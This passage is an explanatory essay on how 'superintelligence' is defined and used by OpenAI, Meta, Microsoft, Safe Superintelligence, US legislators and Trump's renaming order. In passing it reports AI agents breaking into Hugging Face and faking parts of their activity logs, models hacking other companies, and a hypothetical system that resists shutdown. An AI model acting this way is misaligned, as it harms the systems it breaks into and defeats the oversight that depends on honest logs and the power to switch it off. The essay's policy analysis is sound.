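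OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned, it disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the work who said that the team never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

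One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The pledge also covered only computing "to date", so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI's supply grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, an even 5 units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI could have kept a promise that sounded like a fifth of its computing while using only a small share on the problem.

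Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI would focus more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Testing real models is a reasonable priority, but it doesn't show how to supervise a system smarter than its testers.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024). The company promises on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", without defining "safe" or "superintelligence".

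The "Safe" in Safe Superintelligence's name is a promise about how its work will turn out. The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", but it gives no measure for either, so an outsider couldn't tell which was ahead. It argues that it can do better than OpenAI because it has no other products, and so no product launches to compete with safety for chips. Komo's *What is Safe Superintelligence?*, a directory entry, puts the company's value at $32 billion in April 2025, with no revenue. Investors who paid that price will presumably want the product eventually, so the commercial pressure is only delayed.

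In 2026 the company's chief executive signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, counted about 1,337 signatories from the main Western laboratories. Signing the statement is hard to reconcile with advancing as fast as possible, unless the company's safety work was no longer staying ahead of capabilities or the company doubted that its rivals' safety work was.

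### OpenAI looks past AGI

In January 2025, less than eight months after the Superalignment team ended, superintelligence became OpenAI's aim. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which he did not define. Two weeks later, he was calming rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

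That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building "digital superintelligence", again without defining it. He wanted the industry to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also suggested that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it. That claim is about influence, which is not part of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

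By July 2026 Altman was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what came next. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, disagreed, pointing out that the agents that had just attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Unlike Vinge's Singularity, Altman's happens gradually while daily life looks normal, so almost any new AI ability can count as evidence for it.

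### Personal superintelligence

Meta adopted the term "superintelligence" through a hiring campaign. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and gave Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, a central role in its AI operations, which it renamed Meta Superintelligence Labs. On July 30 Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, which says superintelligence is "now in sight" but doesn't define it. He promised everyone a superintelligence, probably delivered through devices such as glasses, that would help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends.

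"Personal" describes who would get the technology and whose wishes it would follow. Zuckerberg contrasted this with the aims of unnamed rivals, who he claimed wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole". The word also makes superintelligence sound less formidable. Bostrom's superintelligence could redesign itself and outwit governments, which makes it an odd fit for everyday tasks such as helping someone remember a birthday.

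In August 2026 Meta followed with a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. The closest it comes to defining the term is "superintelligence beyond human capacity", which is broad enough to include a calculator, because calculators outdo people at arithmetic. Zuckerberg's main argument is about power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He concluded that safety comes from spreading superintelligence widely so that people and their agents check one another.

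He also redefined alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals. He argued that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, alignment to their interests must have been solved, since nobody would adopt an agent they didn't trust. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. Billions of people use these feeds, many of which Meta runs, but Altman had already called them misaligned AI because they are very good at keeping people scrolling against their long-term preferences.

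A balance of power could also fail if one system used computing far more efficiently than everyone else, a problem Zuckerberg partly recognised. He wrote that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and he proposed reserving the significant majority of computing for people's own goals. But if people kept 98% of the world's computing and a system 100 times as efficient had the other 2%, that system would do about twice as much work as everyone else combined. Reserving computing for people works only if the improvements reach their share quickly.

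*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who noted that models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked what made Meta think that "they — or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter. Zuckerberg did offer one check on himself, giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review each release against them.

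### Humanist superintelligence

On November 6, 2025, Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team, led by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Nine days earlier, a new contract with OpenAI had given Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) gives the clearest definition from any of these companies. Suleyman wrote that if AGI means matching human performance at all tasks, superintelligence is when AI "can go far beyond that performance". This definition is slightly stricter than Bostrom's because it covers all tasks.

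But the humanist superintelligence he proposed to build would "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on its autonomy. His main example was a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, while the best doctors solved about 20%. He predicted a "medical superintelligence" with "expert level performance" in diagnosis, which covers one field and isn't far beyond human performance.

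"Humanist" is therefore partly a design limit, which is sensible because narrower systems are easier to check in advance. It is also a promise that the system will always be on humanity's side, though Suleyman said nobody he had met had a reassuring answer on how to guarantee that. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*), but conceded that less safe systems might develop faster. Vinge made the same objection to built-in rules in 1993.

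Three hypothetical programs show how much the names for advanced AI differ in meaning. The first diagnoses illness better than any doctor but does nothing else. The second beats the best people in nearly every field and does whatever its user asks. The third is as capable as the second but resists being switched off.

| Name | Diagnosis only | Broad and obedient | Broad and resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
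| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safe superintelligence | Unclear, no definition | Depends on whether harmful requests count | No |
| Personal superintelligence (Meta) | Probably, like the "superintelligent lawyer" | Yes, if everyone has one | No |
| Humanist superintelligence (Microsoft) | Yes | Probably not, too general | No |

Bostrom's row and Microsoft's are opposites. The program Microsoft most clearly wants is one that Goertzel's circle would have called narrow AI.

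### Wang's warning

On November 22, 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement or of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

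This is far stronger than anything in Bostrom's definition, and the number makes it look more exact than it is. Someone can measure whether a system is 1,000 times faster than a person or runs 1,000 copies, but nobody has a scale for measuring whether one mind is 1,000 times smarter than another. The argument doesn't depend on the number, since a system moderately better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning might already be impossible to control.

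Wang also attacked the "lazy thinking" in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. His own employer had come close to this view in July, when Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Wang objects only to the unconstrained kind of superintelligence. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that after a backlash against his post, Wang wrote that the path was "not inevitable" and pointed to a months-long delay in launching Meta's Muse model.

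### Why companies moved on from AGI

One explanation is that AGI had become too near and too contested to serve as a goal. The best support comes from Altman, who guessed in December 2024 that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with "a long continuation" from there to superintelligence, as TIME reported. At the time, a declaration of AGI could also have ended Microsoft's rights, while superintelligence had no such role in the reported contract terms. There is no evidence that this affected Altman's choice of words, and OpenAI never stopped using the term AGI. Its *Ten years* (2025) still described "the path toward AGI". A wish for clarity can't explain the use of "superintelligence", because most of these companies left it undefined.

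Recruitment and rivalry better explain why Meta and Microsoft made superintelligence a goal. Both trailed the leading laboratories and had to persuade scarce researchers to join them. Suleyman's essay ends with a link to job openings, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the push as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. OpenAI was ahead when it adopted the word in 2023, although its Superalignment announcement was also a recruitment notice.

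Leaders' expectations had changed too. In 2023 OpenAI thought superintelligence seemed "far off" but could arrive within the decade. By mid-2025 Altman thought it was close. Meta's expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 fits this explanation, but also fits a fear of losing to rivals. The statement on pacing AI is better evidence, since laboratory leaders rarely ask governments to help slow their own industry for publicity alone. Wang's concern also predates his job at Meta. He had already written a paper with Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, about how destabilising superintelligence could be, which thezvi discusses in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

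The reasons for adopting the term "superintelligence" probably differed by company. OpenAI's safety team wanted a word for a harder problem, Altman wanted a goal beyond AGI, and Meta and Microsoft wanted to look as ambitious as their rivals.

### A danger and a product

Safety researchers gained a good deal from the change. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, could still describe belief in imminent superintelligence as something from "corners of Silicon Valley". Wang's post had more than 8 million views within half a day, and both a former speechwriter for President Obama and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly treated it as a reason to act, without anyone first having to explain that the subject was respectable.

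Listeners can no longer tell from the word "superintelligence" whether to be afraid. Meta's executives have used it for both an assistant in a pair of glasses and a machine nobody can switch off, so someone who reads that Meta is building superintelligence could reasonably think of either. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of inevitable superintelligence serves the people building it by presenting them as the only ones who can keep everyone safe. This argument fits Safe Superintelligence's pitch well, but it fits Wang's post poorly because he denied that superintelligence was inevitable and admitted that control might fail.

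The product names also make the danger easier to dismiss. If a diagnostic program is called a superintelligence and proves harmless, people may conclude that the warnings about superintelligence were exaggerated, though those warnings were about something else. Politicians who call for a ban on superintelligence, as Representative Yassamin Ansari did in response to Wang, have to make clear whether it would cover Microsoft's medical software.

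## Superintelligence as something to prohibit

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. Within a year, two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would make building superintelligence punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Unlike a petition, a criminal law has to define superintelligence precisely enough for people to know what they may not build.

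### The 2025 statement

The signatories agreed on little besides prohibiting superintelligence. They included Hinton and Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

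The sentence they signed doesn't define superintelligence, and the explanations published alongside it set different thresholds. The statement's preamble referred to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the online copy has a later date), required only that it outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system that outperformed all humans at 60% of cognitive tasks and did badly at the rest would be superintelligent according to the press release but not the preamble.

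Some signatories seem to have understood the statement differently. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought that companies used "superintelligence" to mean AI that imitates humans and makes money from ads, which is closer to Zuckerberg's use of the word than to Bostrom's.

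The conditions for lifting the prohibition are vague too. The institute named no one to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, and it isn't obvious how they could reach one about a system nobody has built. Public buy-in is easier to measure. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% presumably includes people who were unsure and people who wanted development to continue under regulation.

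The vagueness was reasonable in a petition, which had no legal force, and an exact definition would have given Bannon and Rice something to disagree about. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the petition's sentence in the findings of his *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress on March 25, 2026, to stop the construction of new data centres until lawmakers passed safeguards on AI. Findings explain the sponsors' reasons for a bill, so the sentence would have had no direct legal effect.

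### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Three weeks before the statement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to LegisLetter's guide to the bill, *S. 2938*, it defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and may be able to modify itself to get around human control.

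Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition only requires a system to match people in most fields, which is roughly what Hendrycks and his co-authors call AGI. But the senators also included autonomy and self-modification, which Bostrom did not. Those two features have more to do with loss of control than intelligence does. The senators' definition would exclude a highly intelligent system that answered one question at a time and could not change itself.

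In the bill's opening section, the senators describe AI as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Under their definition, a system could count as superintelligent before it reached that level.

The bill would create an evaluation programme rather than ban superintelligence. The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, would run it. Any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

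If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the department would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not give the department power to nationalise a company or order one to stop training. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

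The low bar therefore suits this bill. Officials who decided too early that a system was close to superintelligence would write some unnecessary proposals, but deciding too late might leave Congress no time to act.

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the mention of nationalisation as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously. It mainly criticised the bill for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they trained a system or used it internally, although a superintelligence could threaten everyone before its release. That criticism is a little too harsh, since companies taking steps towards a training run would also have to answer the department's requests. But officials would have to know what to ask for, and the bill's ban on deployment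 covers only access outside the company.

The idea has spread to other proposals. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a much wider package that includes an Energy Department programme with the same name and also covers children's safety online.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban, and pause development of advanced AI until the department had staff and rules.

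In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published with the announcement, Sanders and Casar gave two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would only have to meet one. The first covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or ...", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

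The ability test sets a low threshold, since a system would only have to equal people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text, so readers had to rely on the summary and a press release until September 23.

Descriptions of the ability test varied during September:

| Date | Source | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
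| September 3 | Sponsors' summary | Match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks |
| September 3 | Sponsors' press release | Surpass human intelligence |
| September 23 | Associated Press | Exceed human cognitive ability |
| September 23 | Roll Call | Exceed human cognition across domains |
| September 25 | The Next Web | Beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |

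Sen. Sanders's office announced the bill in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The Associated Press got the bill first, and ABC News ran its story as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) also cover the bill.

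The sponsors probably tightened the wording between the summary and the bill. "Most domains" is stricter than "a broad range", since 30 fields out of 100 is a broad range but not most of them. The second definition also seems to have changed, because the later accounts mention the "destruction" of humanity as well as its disempowerment. It is less certain that the sponsors dropped "match". Reporters could easily have shortened "match or exceed" to "exceed", and Sanders's office used "surpass" on the same day as the summary.

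If the bill covers systems that match human ability, it bans, under another name, what most writers call AGI. If it covers only systems that exceed human ability, a company could legally develop AI up to human level, though it would have trouble proving that it had stopped there.

### The ban on precursors

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026). This makes the ability test much less important, because having any one of the six traits the bill lists is enough. The traits include being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and being able to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical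 or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Under this part of the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties would apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so intentionally.

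According to Stan, the separate pause on advanced AI would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new department to build or sell such systems.

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on September 8 that bills in both the United States and Britain sought to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to pursue international agreements against it. Those agreements would need a shared definition, because otherwise a company could legally train a system in one country for which its staff would be imprisoned in the other.

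### Which systems would be illegal

None of these rules is law, so nobody is breaking them today. If they were law, whether today's best public models were prohibited would depend heavily on which humans they had to outperform.

Suppose testers divided mental work into 100 fields and found that a model beat a typical adult in 80 of them, a typical professional in 45 and the best person alive in five. Compared with typical adults, the model would meet both versions of the Sanders-Casar ability test, "most" and "a broad range". Compared with professionals, it would fail "most" but could still meet "a broad range". Compared with the best people, it would fail both. None of the published descriptions of the bill specifies which comparison applies, so a prosecutor would argue for comparison with typical adults and the defence for comparison with the best people.

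A hypothetical system might beat every scientist at AI research, and be able to design its own successor, but be worse than a typical adult at everything else, including writing a decent letter or planning a holiday.

| Definition | Today's best public models | Superhuman only at AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | No |
| 2025 statement, in its press release | No | No |
| S. 2938 | Arguable | No, one field isn't most |
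| Sanders-Casar, early summary | Probably | Perhaps, as easy to modify |
| Sanders-Casar, later accounts of the ability test | Depends on which humans | Not on ability alone |
| Sanders-Casar, precursor traits | Yes | Yes |

Only the Sanders-Casar rows describe a criminal ban. Under S. 2938, both kinds of system would be legal to build, and a company could release them if it took part in the Energy Department's programme.

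The Sanders-Casar bill, in the last row, is the clearest case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed at least two of the listed traits, because they hacked computers and faked parts of their activity logs. Sanders and Casar said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen is almost certainly right to conclude that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories develop now. Unless the bill's full wording limits it, the trait of deceiving humans is even broader, because a chatbot that can play a convincing liar in a story has some capacity to deceive.

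The early summary's phrase about systems that people can "easily" modify is harder to apply to the research-only system. Human engineers might need years to turn it into a broad superintelligence, but the system is better at AI research than they are, so it might do this in a week. Whether it is easy to modify therefore depends on whether it is allowed to modify itself.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. A lawmaker worried about runaway improvement should therefore care most about a system that outperforms people only at research. Bostrom's definition excludes such a system. The precursor list includes it, but also covers nearly every AI system on the market.

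### Where to set the bar

A ban limited to Bostrom's superintelligence would leave existing products alone, and few people would object to it. But investigators could confirm a violation only after a company had built a system smarter than they are. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, but a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity might well be able to prevent that. The ban would therefore work only if companies stopped before building such a system, and they may not know how close they are to building one.

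The best argument for the precursor list is that a low threshold leaves time to act. Nuclear law also controls precursors, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, before anyone assembles a bomb. However, an inspector can weigh plutonium, and ordinary people have no use for it. The abilities on the Sanders-Casar list come in degrees, and the skill that helps automate AI research is also useful for writing ordinary software.

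If nearly every AI company is breaking the law, the government can choose which ones to prosecute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, raised a similar worry in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He called the proposal naive about the difficulty of benchmarking AI, and thought this would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". Marcus supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. He opposes a permanent unilateral ban, which only another act of Congress could undo.

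Casar responded to the complaint about acting alone by saying that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. He also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A diagnostic system like Microsoft's could still be allowed if it took less than 10^25 operations to train and nobody could show that it had one of the six traits. It probably would not be allowed if it ran on a large general model, as many such systems do.

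Some supporters work for the companies the bill would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Someone who believes that would accept outlawing some useful chatbots to prevent it and would not be swayed much by arguments about imprecise drafting, so the dispute over the bar is partly about how likely disaster is.

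In November, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that Republicans might support. This is a better target because it covers the ability Good's argument depends on, designing better machines, and leaves weapons and deception to other laws. But Schlangen notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The phrase "greatly accelerate" would also need a numerical threshold.

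METR has shown that the pace of AI progress can be estimated. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. A law could set its limit at, say, four times the earlier rate, but evaluators would need time to detect a breach. If they needed six months of data, a company moving at four times the earlier rate would have made two years' worth of progress before they could confirm the breach. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the limit well below the speed they fear.

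Marcus prefers an approach from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Companies could continue developing narrow tools, as well as systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could develop anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had it under control. This resembles the 2025 statement's safety condition, but adds an authority to decide whether a company has met it.

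A large advantage of Aguirre's wording is that nobody has to decide what superintelligence is. The developer has to show control, so doubt about a system's abilities delays the project instead of letting it proceed. Regulators would still have to define the current frontier, and the rule would be poor if they let that baseline rise with every new release. They would also have to decide how much assurance is "high", and there is no agreed test for that.

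The prison terms would work better for acts that a court can establish, such as hiding a training run, lying to inspectors or continuing after an order to stop. Regulators could then set a low threshold for review without criminalizing people who misjudged what a model could do. This would be less simple than a ban, and some of the ban's supporters would reasonably fear that an agency under pressure from rich companies would approve too much.

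Even sympathetic groups did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using the word to mean AI in general.

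## Super Intelligence as the US government's name for all AI

In a speech to the United Nations on September 22, 2026, Trump proposed renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He wanted the change because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the same day that official documents would use the new name, and a week later Trump signed an order requiring this.

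Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art", the word Bostrom had used for machines far more capable than the best humans.

After the speech, Trump asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence". The poll had no option to keep "artificial intelligence", and Stanciuc writes that the order cites no other consultation.

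### The order of September 29

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other "non-statutory" documents.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence, according to the text quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That section describes a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments, for "human-defined objectives". The fuller text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* adds that such systems take in information about their surroundings, use automated analysis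 to turn it into a model, and use the model to work out options.

A spam filter fits this description, so it is Super Intelligence under the order. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It compares each new message with a model built from earlier emails and predicts, say, a 97% chance that the message is junk. Then it moves the message to another folder, which changes a virtual environment. A bank's credit-scoring model also qualifies. From income and payment history, it might predict an 8% chance that an applicant won't repay and recommend refusing the loan.

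Neither program has to be better than a person at anything, because the definition requires predictions but doesn't require them to be accurate. A filter that threw away half of someone's real mail would still qualify. A fixed rule that deletes every message containing the word "lottery" arguably isn't Super Intelligence, even if it makes fewer mistakes than that filter, because it doesn't build a model.

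The machines that Good and Bostrom imagined would almost certainly qualify too. Oddly, the official definition is least clear about machines that pursue their own goals, the kind that made people afraid of superintelligence, because it mentions only human-defined objectives. Such a machine would probably still count, since it only needs to be able to work towards human goals.

A president can't amend a statute by executive order, and this one applies only as far as the law permits. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording unless someone changes them later. The same credit-scoring model therefore has different names in different documents:

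| Document | Name for the credit-scoring model |
|---|---|
| Federal statute | Artificial intelligence |
| Regulation or contract from before the order | Artificial intelligence, unless someone amends it |
| New federal report or web page | Super Intelligence |
| The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence | Not superintelligence, if it has none of the dangerous traits the bill lists |

The mismatch might not last. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose to Congress a legal definition of Super Intelligence and to consider whether it should replace the statute's definition of AI. If he proposed only a new name, the law would cover the same systems, but Congress would have to edit a long list of laws, which Wiley expects to include the CHIPS and Science Act and the acts that authorise federal AI research. If he proposed a higher bar,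 such as outperforming human experts, the term would regain some meaning, but agencies would already have spent two months applying it to systems as simple as spam filters. On December 6, Giella was still giving the borrowed definition.

### The administration's reasons

The administration argues that the old name undersells the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as reported by Stanciuc, argues that "artificial intelligence" implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth. According to the order, today's systems far exceed what anyone envisioned then. It says frontier systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people make discoveries in science and medicine. On December 4 Trump said the technology was "not artificial, it's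 super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Some of this is reasonable, since "artificial" can mean fake as well as man-made, and Goertzel had doubts about the word when he popularised AGI. "Imitation" is also a poor description of what the best systems now do. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the new name reflects a shift already under way from specialised algorithms to versatile systems.

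But these are reasons for renaming frontier systems, and the order renames all AI. A credit-scoring model does automate one discrete aspect of human intelligence, a loan officer's judgement. The history is also doubtful, because Good was writing about ultraintelligent machines only ten years after McCarthy's proposal. A name limited to the most capable systems would have fitted the argument much better. The government already had a category for such systems, the "covered frontier model" of Trump's June order on cyber testing.

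The administration presented the order as a joint project with industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration unveiled the order alongside an accord with AI companies, and that the vice president praised its preference for working with them instead of regulating them. According to Stanciuc, Trump also posted a page from the order with his signature and those of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

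Brockman's and Amodei's signatures are surprising. Brockman had co-written a 2023 OpenAI warning that placed superintelligence far above AGI, and Amodei had stopped using the term AGI because of the hype around it. Signing was an easy way to please the president, so the signatures are weak evidence of what either man thinks "superintelligence" means.

### How the agencies applied it

On October 4, Trump announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Four days later, Trump posted that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the White House was still using the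 term.

Under the order, the State Department told staff in an internal cable to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but to leave legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Vincent's report on the rebrand. In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Even "aspirational" doesn't fit everything the term covers, since it includes spam filters, which nobody is trying to make superhuman.

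The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. The task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its targets include foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud. It will also write rules for prosecuting AI crimes and act as the department's main link to the White House force. The department did not disclose the task force's staff or budget.

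Most of the task force's announced work concerns people who misuse ordinary AI, although its name, in Bostrom's sense of superintelligence, would imply preparing for machines that people can't control. It is also absorbing the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in federal court. It could therefore end up suing to overturn a state law on the dangers of very capable AI.

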